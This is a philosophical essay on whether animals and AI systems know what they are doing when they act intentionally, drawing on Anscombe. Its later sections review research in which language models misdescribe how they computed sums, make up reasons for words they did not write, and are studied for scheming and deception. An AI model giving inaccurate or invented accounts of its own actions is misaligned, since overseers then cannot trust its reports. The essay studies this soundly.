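If we supply the descriptions, we might seem to be making up the bird's intentions. Richter (2020), in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, discusses a dispute about this. Richard Moran and Martin Stone argue that only a verbal expression of intention sets a standard by which an action can be a mistake. Martin Gustafsson, who had discussed the cat in *Anscombe on Animal Intention* (2012), objects that animal intentions would then be a human fiction, since no animal can correct us. He thinks biology supplies the standard,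 because we know that pecking at seed is good for birds of that kind and getting stuck is not. Richter replies that it can be obvious that a dog is trying to eat chocolate, even though chocolate can poison dogs, and that we can see a bird is after seed without knowing its species.

Richter seems to be right about these cases. An animal's behavior can also show that we misjudged its intention. If the cat walks past the bird and settles in a patch of sun, it was probably not stalking. We can therefore ascribe intentions to animals without inventing them, but it doesn't follow that the animals know about their own actions.

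### Knowledge the cat can't express

Anscombe's main argument for the knowledge requirement relies on the reply "I was not aware I was doing that", so it does not apply to the cat. We ask why the cat is slinking along like that, but we answer for it, and the cat can neither accept nor reject the question.

The knowledge Anscombe mentions as a mark of the cat's intention is its perception of the *bird*. She then says that the cat can express neither its intentions nor "any knowledge of its own action". Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, points out that she doesn't deny that the cat has such knowledge. Since she thinks the cat has intentions it can't express, he infers that she thinks the same of its knowledge. The parallel gives his reading some support, but the cat may be unable to express such knowledge because it has none.

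Marcus gives an independent argument that the cat knows what it is doing. Its reason for keeping out of the bird's line of sight is that it is stalking the bird. Marcus follows Hyman in holding that a fact can be an agent's reason only if the agent knows it, so the cat must know that it is stalking. It doesn't find this out by watching itself, so its knowledge is practical. Marcus contrasts the cat with the heart's right ventricle, which pumps blood into the pulmonary artery in order to get it to the lungs. The ventricle has a purpose but no knowledge, and nobody thinks it has intentions.

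The contrast with the ventricle shows that the cat's behaviour depends on knowing *something*. But perhaps the cat only has to know where the bird is and which way the bird is facing. Together with the cat's desire for the bird, these facts explain the cat's route. "Because it is stalking the bird" may be our summary of this explanation rather than a further fact that the cat takes into account.

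### The dog and the bone

Pavese uses a dog to argue against the stronger version of the requirement, on which agents must know that they are acting *intentionally*. Fido is hunting for a bone that he buried. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Fido is intentionally searching for the bone.
2. To know that he is searching *intentionally*, he would need the concept of intentional action.
3. Fido doesn't have that concept.
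4. So Fido is intentionally searching for the bone without knowing that he is searching intentionally.

Pavese suggests that small children raise the same difficulty. She keeps the plain knowledge requirement because she finds it plausible that Fido knows he is *searching for a bone*.

But premise 2 seems to rest on the general principle that nobody can know something without having the concepts needed to think it. If so, Fido can't know that he is searching for a bone unless he has the concepts of searching and of a bone, and perhaps some concept of himself. Pavese could say that these concepts are easier to acquire than the concept of intentional action. That seems true of the concept of a bone, but it is less plausible for searching, because to search for something is to do one thing after another *in order to* find it, and this is most of what the concept of intentional action involves.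 Or she could say that animals know some things without concepts, but then she would have to explain why Fido couldn't also know without concepts that he is searching intentionally.

Pavese's final proposal is even harder for Fido to meet, since it requires agents to know that they are doing one thing in order to do another. He would have to know that he is digging in order to get the bone. Thomas Aquinas denied that animals have such knowledge. In *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?*, in his *Summa Theologiae*, he distinguished two ways of knowing an end. An animal perceives the thing it is after and moves towards it at once. Only a rational being also knows it *as* an end and understands how the means are related to it. Aquinas concluded that animals act voluntarily, but only in an imperfect way. If he was right, Fido may meet the plain requirement but not Pavese's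 final one.

Some philosophers think Aquinas's standard is too high. Elisabeth Camp and Eli Shupe (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action) agree that agents must represent means and ends separately, but argue that an animal can do this with simpler resources than sceptics suppose. For example, it might keep track of one of its own states without representing it *as* a state of that kind. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where their reasons for acting are tied to a particular context. An animal might act for a reason when dealing with a rival, for instance, but be unable to reason similarly elsewhere.

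Davidson would have rejected premise 1 of the Fido example. He held that intentional action is action for a reason, which requires beliefs, and that only creatures with language have beliefs. Castañón Schroder (2025), in *From Practical Knowledge to Forms of Life*, sets out Davidson's argument that to believe something, one must understand that beliefs can be true or false, and that one can understand this only by interpreting what others say. John Searle answered with the example of a cat that chases a bird into a tree. The cat can no longer see or smell the bird but stays ready to spring, and this is hard to explain unless the cat believes that the bird is still up there. Searle held that the cat needn't have any thoughts about truth, as long as it can recognise whether things are as it wants them to be.

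Searle is more convincing in this exchange, at least if we use "belief" in its ordinary sense. But rejecting the knowledge requirement doesn't by itself commit us to saying that animals act intentionally. Davidson rejected the requirement because of the carbon copier case, yet he still denied that a dog like Fido acts intentionally.

### How a dog might show that it knows

Suppose, then, that Fido can have beliefs. What would count as his knowing, without observation, that he is searching for his bone?

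The obvious evidence is how the dog searches. He sniffs along the fence, digs, tries another spot when the first hole is empty, and stops when he has the bone. If a squirrel distracts him, he may chase it and then go back to the same hole. This shows that he has a lasting aim and notices whether he has achieved it. But he notices this by detecting, mainly by smell, whether the bone is there. A dog could do all these things by keeping track of bones and holes, without knowing what he himself is doing.

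Better evidence would be a response to the search itself. A trainer might teach Fido to repeat, on command, whatever he has just been doing, then interrupt his search, lead him to a different garden and give the command. If Fido scratches at the ground as before, he may only be remembering how the movements felt, which would be something like observation. But if the new garden is paved and he noses under the flowerpots instead, he seems to have some grasp of what his digging was for. That would be a fair reason to say he knew what he was doing, though he could not put it into words.

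Anscombe also thought that there is knowledge only where there can be a difference between knowing and merely thinking that one knows. It is hard to see how Fido could be wrong about whether he is searching. Even if he is digging in the wrong place, he is still searching. Other descriptions leave room for error. Anscombe mentions a bird that flies towards daylight and hits a pane of glass. We can say it wrongly thinks it can escape that way.

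"Searching" meets the requirement too easily, because a creature that is trying to find something is thereby searching for it. *Catching a bird* raises the same problems we find with people. Cats miss many of the birds they pounce on. A cat that catches one by a skilful pounce seems to catch it intentionally, but like Pujols when he gets a hit, it could easily have failed. If Pujols doesn't know that he is succeeding, the cat doesn't either, and the reason has nothing to do with language.

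### Purposive and rational action

A defender of the knowledge requirement can avoid all these questions by saying that animals don't act intentionally in the relevant sense. Aristotle allowed that animals and children act voluntarily, but thought only mature human beings are capable of action proper, because it requires deliberation. Ralf Stoecker has argued that acting requires an ability to be guided by arguments. On such views, Fido's search is purposive, since it is directed at getting the bone, but it isn't rational action.

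Boyle's *Essentially Rational Animals* gives this view a general basis. He thinks that rationality transforms the powers we seem to share with other animals, so that our minds differ from theirs in kind. *The Intellectual Animal* reports that he opposes what he calls "additive" theories, on which people have the same powers of perception and desire as other animals, plus an extra power to reflect on their reasons. In a passage that Marcus quotes, Boyle writes that "we are the only creatures that act intentionally", and connects this with acting knowingly and with a power to determine which ends are worth pursuing.

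Others who accept a difference in kind say more about what animal action is. *An Anscombean Approach to Animal Agency* (2018), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, places it between plant growth and the self-conscious action of adults, and treats it as a process with its own order of means and ends. Castañón Schroder holds that practical knowledge makes a person's movements parts of a single action. Animals lack this knowledge, so on this view their movements form a single action only in light of our judgments about how their kind lives.

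Marcus agrees that human and animal action differ in kind, but he thinks that both humans and animals have practical knowledge, so the difference must lie elsewhere. He argues that human intentions are judgments about what to do, which can exist apart from behaviour. A person can decide to catch a mouse tomorrow and not think about it again today. A cat's intention exists only in what the cat is doing, even if that is just lying in wait or struggling to get free. This difference also means that people can be irrational in a way that animals can't. Marcus describes Alan, a graduate student who will get his ideal job if he submits his dissertation by morning. At three o'clock, in despair, he pours coffee over the laptop that holds the only copy. Marcus thinks that Alan still has the aim he is sabotaging, whereas an animal that gives up the means necessary to an aim has given up the aim.

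This seems to be a real difference between Alan and a cat, whether or not we say the cat acts intentionally. But it creates a difficulty for Marcus, who admits he has not solved it. He argues that people know their actions by knowing their own judgments about what to do. If cats make no such judgments, he needs another explanation of how they know what they are doing.

### Is the requirement true by definition?

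If defenders of the requirement exclude Fido, they have to say which sense of "intentional" they are using. If they mean "done with knowledge of what one is doing", the requirement is true only because of how they define the word. No dog, baby or carbon copier could then be a counterexample, and we would learn nothing about action from the requirement.

To avoid this, they need a way of picking out rational agents that doesn't mention knowledge of action. They might use the power Boyle describes, the power to determine which ends are worth pursuing. The requirement would then be that creatures with this power know what they are doing whenever they act on purpose. This is not true by definition, and Fido is not a counterexample to it. But the carbon copier and Pujols both have this power, so leaving animals out doesn't help with the cases that have caused the most trouble.

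A defender might reply that Boyle's view describes human action when the power is working properly, and that the copier's doubts show it working under difficulties. This is reasonable, but it means that intentional action normally involves knowing what one is doing, not that it always requires such knowledge.

There are also reasons to set a less demanding standard for intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that much of what adults do intentionally, such as acting from habit, doesn't seem to involve deliberation or thoughts about thoughts. It also reports the argument that we can't explain how children acquire concepts and reasons unless they are already agents of a simpler kind. A baby might crawl across the room to get a ball, and a year or so later be able to say "Get ball!" on the way. Learning to say this no doubt changes what the child can go on to do, but it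 would be strange if the earlier crawling had not been intentional. Anscombe would have had no reason to deny that it was, since she thought that the bird on the twig acted intentionally without language.

If we count Fido and the baby as acting intentionally, the requirement that agents know they are acting *intentionally* is very hard to defend. The plain requirement that agents know what they are doing is compatible with their lack of language if knowledge can show itself in behaviour and doesn't need sophisticated concepts, though the cat's difficult catch is still a problem for it. The requirement that this knowledge be non-observational doesn't exclude them either, since Fido doesn't seem to learn what he is doing by watching his own movements.

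Pavese's weaker version, which requires only that agents be in a position to know what they are doing, is harder to apply. Fido meets this requirement if he would know that he was searching, were he to believe it. But this might be true even of an animal that could never have the belief, in which case meeting the requirement would show little about the animal's mind.

The requirement that agents know what they are *trying* to do is the safest version of the knowledge requirement for adults, but it has an unexpected problem when applied to animals. To know that it is trying to dig up a bone, as opposed to digging one up, a dog would have to understand that it might fail. A dog may well dig for a bone without understanding this.

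## Intentional action in artificial systems

A dog can search for a bone but can't say that it is searching. A language model, a program that learns to generate text from human writing, can by contrast keep answering the question "Why?", but it is doubtful whether it does anything on purpose and whether its answers have much to do with what it does.

If the knowledge requirement is true, a system that doesn't know what it is doing does nothing intentionally, however well it pursues a goal. A chess program that doesn't represent the fact that it is playing chess, for example, would not be playing intentionally. Evidence about what models know of their own actions would also bear on whether they act intentionally. If the requirement is false, a system might act intentionally even if it gave a wrong account of what it was doing, or no account at all, but it wouldn't follow that any system does.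 On either view, intentional action wouldn't be enough to show that a system is conscious.

### Answering for what one does

A follower of Anscombe might think that AI systems pass her test easily. Suppose someone asks a system that is editing a program why it changed a certain line. It answers that the line was causing a crash, and that the crash matters because the user wants to leave the program running overnight. These answers have the same kind of order as those of the man at the pump. What happens inside the system may seem irrelevant, since Anscombe denied that an intention is an inner event.

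But the answers also have to be true of what the system is doing. If we showed it somebody else's changes and asked why it had made them, it might give an equally orderly series of reasons. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, notes that a single model can play many different roles. One model could give the poisoner's answers and then the hired man's. To decide which answers, if any, are its own, we have to look at what else it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this is hard in ordinary conversation, where a model does almost nothing but produce words. If a system also edits files or runs programs, we can compare its words with those actions.

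Zhang and Varshney apply Anscombe's account to AI in *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025). They hold that people learn to give reasons in communities whose members understand one another, and that a machine can only simulate this. But they are mainly concerned with the people who use the machine. In their example, a man drawing a robot has an AI tool draw the arm. If someone asks why he shaded the arm that way, he can only say that the tool did it like that. They conclude that the tool has reduced his practical knowledge. Someone who works with other people may also lack an answer, but can pass the question on. For example, a sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the plan, but the captain does. Zhang and Varshney think that nobody can defer to an AI tool in this way, because it isn't conscious.

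The man with the drawing tool is intentionally making a picture of a robot, and he knows it, but he is not intentionally shading the arm *in that way*. So the example shows that his action is intentional under fewer descriptions, which also happens when a painter lets wet colours run. Zhang and Varshney reply that the painter can explain the effect through technique, but a user who chose the tool for its loose shading could say something similar. Their point about consciousness is less convincing. The sailor can defer to the captain because the captain knows why the rope needs hauling, and we would need a further argument that only a conscious being could know this. Anscombe also thought that a cat has intentions, although it can't exchange reasons with anyone. So on her view, a machine's inability to exchange reasons wouldn't show that it has no intentions.

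Keshet (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires agents to attribute their actions to themselves, and that language models fall short because their outputs are "neither owned as commitments nor guided by reasons". According to Keshet, learned probabilities that link inputs to outputs fully characterise how a model works. That may be true, but a full account of the nerves and muscles in the arm of the man at the pump wouldn't mention poison either. We seem to need experiments to find out whether reasons guide a model's outputs. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes a similar line about beliefs and desires. It defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. A system could have both without representing its own actions at all, so this view doesn't settle whether any system meets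 the knowledge requirement.

Another objection is that an AI system's goals are not its own. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, holds that such systems can pursue goals and even set themselves smaller ones, but that people set the larger goals that these serve. Popa concludes that the systems aren't morally responsible for what they do. If so, we should ask who designed a system when it causes harm. But this doesn't give us reason to deny that the system acts intentionally, since Anscombe's shopper buys the butter intentionally even if his wife gave him the list.

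### A definition without self-knowledge

Some computer scientists have looked for a definition of intention that they can apply without asking the system anything. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention *with which* an agent acts, as distinct from intentional action and from intentions for the future. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it once guaranteed to have the same outcome.

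In one of their examples, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. Suppose their growth is worth 10 to her and the effort of watering is worth -1. Suppose watering also wets the path, and she doesn't care whether the path gets wet.

| What Alice does | What is guaranteed anyway | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Waters the plants | Nothing | 9 |
| Doesn't water them | Nothing | 0 |
| Doesn't water them | The plants grow | 10 |
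| Doesn't water them | The path gets wet | 0 |

If the plants were going to grow anyway, Alice would do better not to water them (10 against 9), so she waters them intending to make them grow. If the path were going to get wet anyway, she would still do better to water the plants (9 against 0), so she doesn't intend to wet the path.

The general condition compares the agent's actual policy, π, with an alternative, π′, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

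*expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it*

and if no smaller set of outcomes would do. The second part is for people who act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to save tax, and no one of these benefits would be enough to make her give. She intends all three, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because it plays no part in making the gift worthwhile. (The full definition also lets the intended outcomes vary with circumstances that the agent can't control.)

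Ward and colleagues don't discuss the man at the pump, but their definition fits Anscombe's view of him, since only the conspirator would stop pumping if the household were going to be poisoned anyway. Under the definition, agents can intend only what they think they can affect, but they don't have to know, or even believe, that they are succeeding. So the carbon copier intends to make ten copies, however much he doubts that he is succeeding.

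Because the definition doesn't require knowledge, however, it needs another way to exclude flukes. Suppose someone pulls the lever of a slot machine and wins. Pulling it would have been pointless if the jackpot had been coming anyway, so by the paper's definition this person "intentionally causes" the win. Ward and colleagues could fairly answer that they never set out to define intentional action, but then their definition can't replace an account of control.

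Because an AI system's beliefs are hard to examine, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which researchers fix an outcome in advance and see whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to programs that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. A program trained only on levels with the coin at the far right kept running to the right even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. A program trained with the coin in many places went for the coin.

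They also told GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, that its goal was to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, but continued if the user suggested an apple. In a harder case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused to translate them. By the test, GPT-4 had translated the instructions *in order to* teach the user to make C-4.

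Ward and colleagues offer two explanations for this. GPT-4 may not have identified the French text as being about C-4 until the user mentioned it, or the mention may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. In the first case, GPT-4 is like Oedipus, who didn't know whom he was striking. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing under what description GPT-4 represented its action, which is the kind of question the behavioural test was meant to avoid.

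Later work has used this definition and similar ones. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts it for research on deception and calls it "behavioral rather than mentalistic". But the paper assesses intent by asking whether an algorithm was designed in order to cause an outcome, which seems to show what the designers intended and not what the system does. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from Duff's legal definition, under which people intend a result if they want it, believe that their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. It suggests that a system that has learned from rewards could meet this definition without planning, though it acknowledges that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, uses "want" only in a "purely behaviorist sense". That sense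 may be enough for predicting what a system will do, but not for deciding whether it knows what it is doing.

### Describing a method and describing a habit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that a model said it had added two numbers by the method taught in schools when it had computed the sum another way. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, cites this work as evidence that models can misdescribe how they calculate.

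Anscombe would not have expected the model to know its own mechanism, since people who add don't know what their neurons are doing. The model was also right about what it was doing under one description, adding those two numbers. But people carry a digit to the next column on purpose, so the model was wrong about more than its mechanism. It described intentional steps that it hadn't taken. Similarly, someone who knows by heart that seven eights are fifty-six would know which numbers they had multiplied but, when asked how, might make up that they had counted up in sevens.

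The sum is correct, and the model's description needs correcting, like the detective's list. This mismatch is therefore not what Anscombe called a mistake in performance. If the model had written out the steps before giving the answer, they could have guided the calculation, and failing to carry a digit would then have been a mistake in performance.

Other studies concern models' reports of their own habits. Lindsey describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices and then asked them to describe their predisposition when choosing between lotteries. The models described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained two models to make decisions using randomly generated weights, which set how much each feature of an option should count. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training made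 their reports more accurate.

These models did not infer their habits from their outputs, so their reports resemble knowledge without observation in one respect. But the knowledge requirement is about what an agent is doing now, and someone can know that they are a gambler without knowing that they are gambling now. The descriptions don't seem to help produce the choices either, since the same training produced both. If a model that calls itself risk-seeking picks the safer lottery, we would conclude that its description was inaccurate, not that it had chosen wrongly. As far as these experiments show, then, the models' knowledge is speculative.

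### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey tested whether Claude models can detect changes to their own internal states. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. To represent a concept, Lindsey recorded the activations when a model was about to talk about a certain word and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that someone might insert "thoughts" into its mind, added the concept's representation to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the insertion before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion.

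Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show a model monitoring its own states. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced the Claude results, with few false alarms on normal trials. The researchers also ran trials in which they inserted nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Both models tended to label these trials as insertions too. They couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart, even when the possible answers included a manipulated prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual, though they couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. They also report Lederman and Mahowald's related criticism that models detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept.

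Other follow-ups are more favourable. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in the probabilities open models gave to possible answers, even though their actual answers usually denied any insertion. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Rivera and Africa in which extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5 per cent, with no false alarms, and the models named 71.2 per cent of concepts they had not seen in training.

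None of these results is much evidence about practical knowledge, because inserting a concept is not something the model does. A person who could feel a magnetic pulse in their brain would know something about their own mechanism, but they might know no more about their actions than the rest of us. A model that discovered its plans by inspecting its activations would also know them by a kind of observation, which Anscombe contrasted with practical knowledge. So neither the 80 per cent of insertions that Opus 4.1 missed nor the 95.5 per cent that another model caught is evidence about whether those models know what they are doing.

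Another of Lindsey's experiments comes much closer to Anscombe's question. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the answer himself, for example "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model typically replied that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had inserted the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Inserting an unrelated concept, or inserting the right one after the word had appeared, had much less effect.

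Here the model is asked about an action, and its answer depends partly on something like an earlier plan, not just on the text. This supports the view that models have some grasp of what they mean to do. But the model that accepted "bread" as its own was wrong, because Lindsey had written the word. Its mistake is a little like that of the paralysed patients who said that a motionless hand had moved. A model can represent what it was going to say and still have to read the conversation to find out what it did say.

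A proponent can reply that this was a trick, and that models normally do write their own words. Lindsey notes that inserting these concepts strongly enough also makes models talk about them. So the same kind of internal state can lead a model both to produce a word and to accept it as intended. If this happens in ordinary conversation, a model that says it meant to use a word may be right, and not just by luck. The experiments haven't shown that it does, and models made up explanations for thinking of bread, which is a reason for caution about their answers to "Why?". The same caution applies to people, who also invent reasons for choices they never made.

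Lindsey also asked models to write out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations represented aquariums more strongly than when he told them *not* to think about aquariums. He suggests that this ability may not require awareness of internal states. If so, a model may have some control over its states without knowing that it is exercising that control, though he did not ask the models whether they were succeeding.

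### Plans that come before the action

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act. This text is a better candidate for practical knowledge than a later report, because it may help to produce the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of such reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, a small, openly available OpenAI model. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately.

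In the first tenth of its reasoning, the model assigned an average probability of 35 per cent to the direction it would eventually take. By the last quarter, this had risen to 92 per cent. Its preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence that stated the choice. In all but one of these, the preference had settled before that sentence, usually by several hundred words or parts of words.

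People often make up their minds before they say what they are going to do, and "I'm going left" can still express an intention when they say it. A model's stated choice could therefore express an intention even if it records something already settled. The rest of the text also seems to affect the choice. When Okcu and colleagues joined the reasoning from one decision to the grid from another, the model gave a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the direction that matched the reasoning and 13 to 17 per cent to the one that matched the grid. In another test, they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This changed its choice every time when the direction it would otherwise have ended up taking had a probability below 70 per cent, and 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was 95 per cent or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 per cent of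 cases.

So what the model writes helps determine what it does, as a shopping list helps determine what a shopper buys. But the model also follows a sentence inserted by someone else, even one that recommends a worse move. Anscombe's shopper may follow his wife's list too, but he knows that it is a list of things to buy and would query an absurd item. These experiments don't show whether the model understands its plan in a comparable way, and Okcu and colleagues say that their use of words such as "belief" and "commitment" is not evidence of intentionality.

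Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model reported that a wall blocked a direction and took that direction anyway. These cases don't establish that the model was unaware of what it was doing. The researchers obtained the reports by questioning the model separately about the same grid, so we know only that it could identify the wall when asked. Someone who trips over a step could often have told you that the step was there. Even if the model didn't know that it was walking into a wall, it might still have known that it was moving left, and that may be the only description under which the move was intentional.

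A better test would be to see what a system corrects when its words and its action disagree. Suppose a programming system writes "I am renaming this function in every file" and misses a file. If it treats its statement as the shopper treats his list, it will go back and rename the function there. If it treats the statement as the detective treats his notes, it will change "every file" to "every file but one". Going back would prove little if the user had asked for the renaming, since the system might just be following the request. It would be more informative if the system announced something nobody had asked for, such as going through the files in alphabetical order, and then went back for one it had skipped. None of the experiments described here tests this.
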